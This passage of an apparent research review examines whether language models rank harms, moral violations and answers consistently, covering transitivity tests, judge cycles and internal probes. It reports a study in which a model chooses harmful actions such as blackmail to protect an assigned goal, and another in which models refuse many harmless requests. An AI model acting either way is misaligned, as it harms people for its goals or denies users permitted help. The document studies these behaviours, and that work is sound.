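The instability is more serious. Swapping the order of the two vignettes changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In two of the other four, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each repeated the same cycle when comparing a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy insulting a woman's looks, and a retired general disparaging American products. In the remaining two, GPT-5.2 gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

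Some of the changes were almost complete reversals. In Grok's most severe block, the two rankings disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs. For each of these 20 pairs, Grok must have favoured the same position both times, whichever vignette was there. One of the two rankings came from the only set of choices in which Grok satisfied the nine-tenths rule. Its choices there were transitive and decisive, but the position of the vignettes largely determined them.

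A habit like this can produce a perfect result. If an experimenter lists the seven principles and always shows the earlier one first, a model that always answers "1" will satisfy all three rules, and its ranking will match the list. Position may therefore partly explain the order in some of the 36 transitive sets, and the comparison with coin tosses can't rule this out.

Choices can be transitive but unstable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the extreme example of a method that shuffles a list at random and then answers every comparison from the shuffled list. It never contradicts itself, but each new shuffle gives an unrelated ranking. They had three small language models decide which homeless people seeking housing and which emergency patients should get priority. On all four datasets, Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles but Qwen2.5-7B gave the most repeatable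 rankings, even though Qwen2.5-7B had the most cycles on three of them.

### One score per harm

The Bradley–Terry model introduced earlier goes further than a ranking, because it also predicts how clear each choice should be. If s is an item's score, the probability of judging A worse than B is

P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts a 73% probability that A is judged worse than B, 73% that B is judged worse than C, and 88% that A is judged worse than C. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best predict the observed probabilities. At the best fit, each item's predicted probabilities of being judged worse than the other items add up to the same total as its observed ones.

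These scores can hide a cycle. Suppose a language model judges A worse than B 70% of the time, B worse than C 70% of the time, and C worse than A 60% of the time. Each item's probabilities of being judged worse add up to 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, and the best-fitting scores are about 0.13, 0 and −0.13. The fitted model gives a 57% probability that A is judged worse than C, although the observed probability was 40%. The cycle shows up only when the fitted order is compared with the data, where it matches the direction of two of the three pairs.

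Other ways of fitting utilities can also hide cycles. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' forced choices between outcomes. In this model, each outcome's value varies randomly around an average, and the outcome with the higher average is chosen more than half the time. Because each outcome has a single average, the fitted order is always transitive. The evidence for coherent preferences therefore has to come from how well the utilities predict choices, especially choices left out of the fit.

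Jaipersaud and Creager report such predictions for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They asked the model to compare all 231 pairs of 22 harms, which included sending a false status message, threatening to reveal an affair, disabling a hospital's patient monitors and causing a hundred deaths. They put each question in five wordings and both orders, averaged the ten probabilities, and fitted one score per harm. The order of the scores matched the observed direction for 98% of pairs, and for 96% of pairs left out of the fit.

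### Trading goals against harms

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested whether the scores predict a different kind of choice. They scored 14 goals in the same way, by asking which would be worse to lose. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths. They then paired each goal with 18 of the harms, giving 252 conflicts, and told the model in each case that it could preserve the goal only by doing the harm.

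For each conflict they measured the margin D, the log-odds that the model chose the harm over losing the goal, and fitted

D = α + β·(importance of the goal) − γ·(severity of the harm)

Under this formula, replacing an unimportant goal with an important one raises the margin by the same amount whether the harm is a small lie or blackmail. The formula explained 56% of the variance on conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 23% for the importance of the goal alone and 30% for the severity of the harm alone. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm's severity raised the variance explained only to 59%, so the two effects are roughly additive.

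When Jaipersaud and Creager estimated a separate effect for each goal and harm from the conflicts themselves, the sum of these effects explained 81%. The severity scores therefore omit much of what each individual goal or harm contributes to a trade-off. A harm's weight against other harms is related to its weight against goals, but the two are different quantities and may rank the same harms differently.

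The trade-offs were only moderately stable. When Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, the margins moved towards refusing the harm, and their ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with the original ranking.

### Why the two results seem to conflict

One study reports a match of 98%, while in the other, moral choices fail a test of transitivity in 24 of 60 sets. Much of the difference arises because the first study counts pairs and the second counts whole sets, and a single wrong pair can make a set fail.

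The paper by Wasson and colleagues gives enough detail to estimate how many pairwise choices fit a ranking. Any set of choices has a ranking that contradicts no more pairs than there are cyclic triples. Their 60 sets contain 1,260 pairs and 39 cyclic triples, so the best rankings would together match at least 97% of the choices. Qwen's choices contradicted the fitted order in four or five of the 231 pairs. A single contradiction between harms a few places apart could create a cycle, so Qwen might well have failed the majority rule if tested on all 22 harms.

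The studies still differ on how stable the rankings are. The rankings of moral violations changed with the order of presentation, but Qwen's ranking of harms hardly changed when Jaipersaud and Creager left out any one wording or reversed the order of the options, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96. The range of the harms, the averaging over prompts, and the choice of models are possible reasons for the difference.

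The list of harms ranges from a ten-minute delay to a hundred deaths, whereas Wasson and colleagues deliberately grouped vignettes of similar severity into blocks. The highest and lowest ratings in a block were only 0.9 to 1.4 points apart on a five-point scale of wrongness.

A wide range of scores can hide inconsistencies. Suppose three harms have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but the wording lowers the margin of the first over the third by 0.6. That margin becomes −0.2, so the third harm ranks above the first and the choices form a cycle. If the scores were 8, 4 and 0, the same disturbance would lower the margin only from 8 to 7.4, and no cycle would form.

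The evidence mostly supports this explanation. Qwen's few contradictions were among harms with similar scores. A Spearman correlation of 0.96 across 22 harms is also consistent with a typical harm moving almost two places, which could completely reorder a group of seven similar ones. In the moral study, the two blocks with the narrowest range of ratings satisfied the majority rule in 9 of 20 sets, compared with 27 of 40 for the other four. This support is only weak, because one of the two narrow blocks accounts for the whole difference.

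Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cyclic triples in their data on housing and emergency care stayed about the same as they added cases. This follows from their sampling, because they drew random subsets of the same cases, and a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the full set. The result appears to be evidence against transitivity because they also prove that, when a Bradley–Terry model has equally spaced scores, the share falls towards zero as the list grows, since almost all cycles involve close neighbours. But in the proof each new item extends the range of the list, so the proof does not apply to random subsets of a fixed set of cases.

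Jaipersaud and Creager averaged ten versions of each question before fitting the scores, which would cancel any steady preference for options in one position. Averaging probably made the order more consistent, but it is unlikely to explain all of the consistency, because the ranking hardly changed when they reversed the options.

The two studies have no model in common. Under identical conditions, the number of transitive sets Wasson and colleagues found varied from 4 for Llama 4 to 10 for GPT-5.2, so the choice of model could matter a great deal. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of range, one could give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the moral vignettes and GPT-5.2 the 22 harms.

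### How averaging can create an order

Averaging can do more than remove noise. In an invented example, a model compares a theft, a lie and an insult under three prompts. The tables show which act it judges worse in each pair, and with what probability.

| Prompt 1 | Judged worse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or lie | theft | 0.9 |
| Lie or insult | lie | 0.6 |
| Theft or insult | insult | 0.6 |

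| Prompt 2 | Judged worse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or lie | theft | 0.6 |
| Lie or insult | lie | 0.9 |
| Theft or insult | insult | 0.6 |

| Prompt 3 | Judged worse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or lie | lie | 0.7 |
| Lie or insult | insult | 0.7 |
| Theft or insult | theft | 1.0 |

All three prompts produce a cycle. Under the first two, the model rates the theft worse than the lie, the lie worse than the insult and the insult worse than the theft. Under the third, the cycle runs the other way. The average probability that the theft is worse than the lie is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6, and the averages for the lie over the insult and the theft over the insult are also 0.6. The averaged choices therefore rank the theft as worst, then the lie, then the insult, an order the model gives under none of the prompts. None of the three sets of probabilities satisfies the mixture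 rule, but their average does.

Wasson and colleagues found this effect in their data. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the majority rule and the mixture rule. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Gemini's averaged choices satisfied the mixture rule, though none of its 12 individual sets did. In one of those sets, the averaged ranking matched the direction of Gemini's choices for only 1 of the 21 pairs.

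Averaging can create a fit to the mixture rule but can never remove one, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Averaging can remove a fit to the majority rule, and Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two sets each follow a ranking but their average is cyclic. In real data, Llama 4's averaged choices contain 11 cyclic triples out of 35, more than any of its individual sets and more than the roughly 9 expected from coin tosses.

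GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, under both orders of presentation. The paper incorrectly reports that it matches none of the model's individual sets, though the same claim is true for DeepSeek and Grok.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged order an artefact, but it might partly reflect a real preference. Suppose a model's log-odds of judging A worse than B are 0.5 because of the content, plus 2 if A comes first or minus 2 if it comes second. The model then picks A as worse 92% of the time when A comes first and 18% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which correctly shows a slight preference for picking A that the effect of position had hidden.

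This defence works for averaging over the two orders of presentation, but less well for averaging over blocks, because each block contains different vignettes and a model may reasonably judge one violation of sanctity to be much worse than another. The study averaged over both at once. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so others could average over only the two orders within each block and count how many of the 30 results are transitive.

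### Cycles among models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others, and these judgements provide more evidence on pairwise choices. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries of 30 news documents on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each document had eight summaries, giving 56 triples. Depending on the judge and the criterion, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic on average, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

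Gupta and Kumar argue that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages. The share of documents with a cycle is higher than the average rate partly because each document has 56 chances to contain one. If cycles occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would contain at least one, close to the 33% Gupta and Kumar observed for Llama-3.1-70B on coherence.

For Mistral-Small, the average does not show how concentrated the cycles were in certain documents. At its rate of 4.1% for coherence, about 90% of documents would have at least one cycle if cycles occurred independently, but only half did. In the worst document, 17 of 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic, more than the 14 expected from coin tosses and close to the maximum of 20. A user who knew only the average would have no reason to distrust the judge's ranking for that document.

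Judges also produce more cycles when the options are close in quality. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*) had LLM judges compare models' responses to a varied set of instructions, and averaged the judgements over both orders of presentation. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.45% did when all three were similar. This supports the explanation based on range. But with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% in every condition, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, which suggests that a wide range helps only if the judge can detect the differences.

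When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. The averaged order is useful for judging which model does better overall. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between all the models gave a Spearman correlation of 96.4% with a public ranking based on human votes, compared with 95.0% when each model was compared with only one fixed opponent. But the averaged order can't show which response GPT-4-Turbo will prefer for a particular instruction, and a hospital or court that used a model's judgement would usually care about the particular case.

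Counting only the direction of each choice also discards how probable that choice was. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking a judge's most probable answer with averaging its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. A cycle of three choices that each have a probability of 51% is therefore weaker evidence of a real contradiction than a cycle in which each has a probability of 99%, although the majority rule treats them alike.

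In the same study, writing out reasoning first made the judges' probabilities more extreme and often made their numerical scores less accurate, but it usually helped smaller models pick the better of two responses. All five models in the moral study answered without reasoning, so models that reason first may not show the same cycles and reversals.

### People reverse their judgements too

People are also inconsistent, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge. They cite experiments in which the order of scenarios or the wording of a question changed people's moral judgements, but leave open whether these effects are larger in language models. If the effects are about the same size in both, reversals alone can't show that a model lacks moral preferences unless they also show that people lack them.

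But choices that depend on presentation can still reflect a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues (2025), whose design Wasson and colleagues adapted, found that people's moral judgements were generally transitive once the analysis allowed for variation in their answers. Most people ranked violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, as did four of the five models after their answers were averaged.

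The comparison is also somewhat biased against the models. Researchers estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers, so they normally allow for sampling error and don't count 49 choices out of 100 as a clear violation. The models' probabilities are exact, so 49.9% fails the majority rule. A fairer test would apply the same margin of error to people and models, and would show people each pair in both orders.

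Even if people are equally inconsistent, the consequences may differ, because different nurses or caseworkers make different mistakes, while one model may apply the same arbitrary preference to everyone it ranks. Pokharel and colleagues make this point about housing and emergency care. When a judge's choices contain many cycles, a person's place in the queue depends partly on how the ranking method happens to resolve them.

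## Internal order compared with the model's answers

A model whose answers are inconsistent might still have a consistent order in its activations. Several studies have measured both in the same model, and they mostly find that a probe gets the order right far more often than the model's answers do. The model may have an order that it doesn't use when answering, or the researchers may have asked the question badly.

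### Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave language models pairs of numbers, with one in scientific notation and the other written out. The models made no mistakes when both numbers had the same notation.

To collect answers, the researchers showed each model one solved example and then the question. For the probe, they left out the example, saved the activation on the prompt's last token, and trained a linear classifier on 8,000 labelled pairs to predict whether the first number was larger. They also fine-tuned the models on those pairs, either with the usual objective alone or with the probe's objective added. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,600 new pairs.

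| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
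| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |

GPT-4.1, a larger model whose activations aren't public, answered 94.19% of the pairs correctly. The probe on Qwen3-8B was wrong on 1.12% of pairs, so it must have agreed with that model's answers on about 70%.

### What the probes may have read

Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the activation on its last token. In Mistral-7B, the median error was 2.3% on these prompts and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. R² on the prompts was above 0.998, but because the numbers had two to nine digits, a probe using only the digit count would reach about 0.99. The 2.3% error is better evidence because the digit count alone can't give that precision.

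The researchers conclude that a single direction encodes the size of numbers in both notations, but the probe may have created that direction by adding two others. For example, a network could store the base-10 logarithm of written-out numbers in one entry and of numbers in scientific notation in another, so that 580 becomes (2.763, 0) and 5.7 × 10² becomes (0, 2.756). A probe with the weights (1, 1) would rank them correctly even though the network has no common scale. A probe trained only on written-out numbers would ignore the second entry and fail on scientific notation. In Mistral-7B, R² fell to 0.56 when a probe trained on written-out numbers was tested on scientific notation, and to 0.34 in the reverse case. The two encodings therefore seem to overlap only in part.

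The comparison probe has a different problem, because it can succeed without using the exponent. According to the paper, both numbers in a pair have the same number of digits before one is converted to scientific notation, so comparing the leading digits, such as 5.7 and 5.8, is enough. Pairs such as 9.1 × 10² and 1,200, where the smaller number has the larger leading digits, would better test magnitude.

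The last token's activation might also contain both magnitudes separately, in which case the probe does the subtraction. In four of the seven models, however, the comparison probe did much better on close numbers than comparing the two predicted magnitudes did, so those models probably compute something about the pair.

### How much of the gap comes from the question

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2-7B always chose the position of the example's right answer. Yuchi and colleagues say in their error analysis that this answer came second in the original example, but it comes first in the prompts they print. These two models were copying the position of the example's answer, so their scores of about 50% are weak evidence about whether they can compare numbers.

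More examples helped every model, but adding more than about five helped little. Even then, the seven open models stayed near chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580.

Each probe also learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model had only one when it answered. Fine-tuning the model on the same pairs raised the average accuracy of its answers from 57% to 92%, compared with 96% for the probes. This improvement doesn't prove that the order was available to the model before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the network and may have taught it the comparison.

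Adding the probe's objective raised the average by another 3.2 points. About half of that gain comes from one model, the distilled Qwen, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. I consider this evidence suggestive, because the added objective also gives the model the right answer a second time for each pair. Before accepting their interpretation, I would need to see the effect of applying the same amount of extra supervision elsewhere in the network.

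### When the model has the order but the wrong threshold

A model can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one and still give the same answer every time. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering with the first number are 1 when that number is larger and −1 when it is smaller, but a bias toward the second number subtracts 3. The log-odds are then −2 or −4, so the model always answers with the second number and scores 50%. Moving the threshold from 0 to −3 makes every answer correct.

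Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, 2026) found this pattern in a small Qwen3 model. They asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe tested on new logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached an AUC of 0.89 without any probe.

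Choosing a new threshold on other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four solved examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mainly by shifting the scores towards the threshold. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the output scores were almost as informative as the probe, with an AUC of 0.980 compared with 0.989. Some of that model's errors occurred because 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses contained neither "yes" nor "no".

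Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for uninformative answers. If the output scores rank the cases well, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the network has information that doesn't reach the output. If neither ranks them well, there is no sign that the network has the information. On a task about positions in a maze, the probe reached 0.58 on long paths, which is close to chance. On short paths it reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output scores, so some information did not reach the output.

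A wrong threshold could explain much of the gap for numbers, especially in the two models that chose by position. But Yuchi and colleagues don't report output scores for the two options, so this is a guess.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

An unused order and a badly asked question predict different results in the following tests:

- Compare the model's probabilities for the two complete answers, in both orders of presentation, and set the threshold on separate pairs. If this closes the gap, the question was at fault.
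- Give the probe and the model the same prompt. A solved example might change the activations as well as the answer.
- Count agreement item by item. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for the capabilities that a query requires. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the probe got all three labels right in 29.6% of queries, and only the model's answer did in 3.6%.
- Keep difficulty constant. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares the same problem with and without an inserted error, so a probe can't succeed by recognising hard problems.
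- Test the probe on a notation or range of numbers that it wasn't trained on, and compare it with a predictor that sees only the text.
- Move the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes.

A network may also represent what is true separately from what it will say. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes on whether a maths problem was solvable and another on whether the model would call it solvable. Both sets performed well above chance, and the paper concludes from the angle between their directions that the two representations are distinct. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, as with Singh's probes for digits, sizes and months.

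### Looking for an order without labels

Labels are easy to obtain for numbers, but there is no agreed ranking of all harms. In 2023, Stoehr and colleagues tried to find an ordering direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent ranking, adapts contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues developed to find a direction for truth.

The truth method pairs a question answered "yes" with the same question answered "no". A probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

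(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the trivial solution.

Stoehr and colleagues first applied this loss to prompts that compared two items. They then gave each item its own prompt and score, and tried three other losses:

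- The margin loss asks any two scores to differ by at least a fixed amount.
- The triplet loss asks each item's distances to two others to differ by at least a fixed amount.
- The ordinal regression loss asks the items in a list to occupy different ranks.

None of these losses specifies which item should rank higher. With a margin of 0.2, the margin loss is zero for all 24 ways of assigning the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95 to four items. The ordinal loss is also the same for every assignment. The triplet loss penalises equal spacing, because a middle item is then equally far from its two neighbours. The order the probe finds must therefore come from how the activations are arranged.

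### Results against prompting, and later doubts

Stoehr and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, including adjectives ranked by intensity, countries by size and product reviews by stance. In two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes ranked items better than prompting did. In the larger MPT-7B, the probes did at least as well as prompting, but the gap was smaller. The triplet loss gave the best results on average.

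The scores are inflated because the evaluation reverses a ranking when that improves the result. This puts the chance baseline above 50%. If the researchers choose the direction separately for each list of five items, a random ranking gets 66% of pairs right on average. Reversal also raises the scores for prompting, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison.

Later work on the truth method gives more reason for caution. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth, has a probe with the lowest possible loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the second term of the loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. When they trained probes on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points, accuracy averaged 99% on statements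 about cities but 82%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, on another dataset. Their reformulation removes the dependence on the starting point and performs about as well.

Removing the randomness doesn't ensure that the probe finds the intended property. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to reduce the influence of irrelevant features by changing how the activations are normalised. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on data with distracting features, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with one answer, and found no method reliable. When political leaning competed with factual correctness, most methods found political leaning, regardless of which the prompt asked about.

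Stoehr and colleagues reply that their aim is to produce good rankings, which they checked on lists that the probe hadn't seen. That is a fair defence when the correct ranking is known. But with a list of harms, the probe might sort by how long or graphic the descriptions are, and the loss wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Dangerous outcomes and alarming words

The wording of a request can hide whether answering it would cause harm. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) built 600 requests, each with a background sentence that sounds alarming or innocent and a question that is harmful or harmless to answer. A request is matched if the background's tone fits the outcome and mismatched if it doesn't. "How to kill a Python process?", for example, sounds violent but is about stopping a program.

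The researchers trained a linear probe only on matched requests, where wording and outcome always agree, and tested it on mismatched ones. The training labels were therefore equally consistent with a probe that relied on wording and one that relied on outcome. A probe that relied on wording would get every mismatched request wrong. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe's predictions matched the outcome almost perfectly, though its accuracy dropped in later layers.

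This is a better design than training on all four combinations, but sentence order may have contributed to the result. If the question always comes last and the probe uses activations from the end of the request, those activations may reflect the question more than the background. Putting the question before the background would test this.

The model's responses followed the outcome much less closely. It gave harmful answers to 60.6% of innocently worded requests and refused 26.0% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Wu and colleagues call this consequence-blindness, which overstates it, because a model that followed only the wording would score 100% on both measures.

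Among 12 other models, those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to refuse more harmless requests. A shift in the refusal threshold would produce this trade-off. Fine-tuning Qwen on reasoning about consequences had a similar effect, reducing harmful answers to 16.7% but raising unnecessary refusals to 53.2%. The probe and the responses may therefore differ partly in their thresholds. The probe's labels, like those of most harm probes, don't distinguish degrees of danger.

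### Preferences in Gemma-3-27B

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) went further by also changing the activations and measuring the effect on choices. They repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B which of two tasks it would do and fitted one score to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations for each task on its own.

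On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted scores was 0.867, or 0.834 when the probe was trained on no tasks from the same topic. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.867 means that about 83% of pairs have the same order in both sets. The probe also did better than one trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model, so it probably detects more than the subject of the task.

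Prompting the model to play an evil character changed its preferences, and the new preference scores correlated at −0.146 with the old ones. The original probe, applied to the evil character's activations, correlated at 0.243 with the new scores. The probe therefore partly followed the change, but it ordered only an estimated 58% of pairs correctly.

Gilg and colleagues steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. Over the range of strengths they report, the probability of choosing the first of these tasks rose from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction had no effect. The same direction also controlled choices under six other personas. This is good evidence that the direction can influence choices, although several directions at right angles to one another also predict the preferences.

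The result may not hold for other models. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even better, with a correlation of 0.943, but steering the model along the probe's direction produced no comparable change in choices. A probe also failed to transfer between the default assistant and a version of that model fine-tuned to be sadistic.

### Which requirements the studies test

| Study | Transitivity | Monotonicity | Stability | Agreement |
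|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuchi and colleagues | not tested | yes, for the size of numbers | partly, across two notations | yes, through overall accuracy |
| Stoehr and colleagues | guaranteed when each item has one score | yes, but the direction may be reversed | partly, across lists | only by comparing accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | not tested | two levels only | yes, when wording and outcome conflict | yes, at two levels |
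| Gilg and colleagues | guaranteed by the scores | no external truth to test against | no, because personas change the preferences | yes, including by steering |

The main property left untested is transitivity. Yuchi and colleagues' comparison probe reads an activation that contains information about both numbers, so its judgements could form a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Testing this would require comparing all three pairs from each set of three numbers and counting cycles separately in the probe's judgements and the model's answers.
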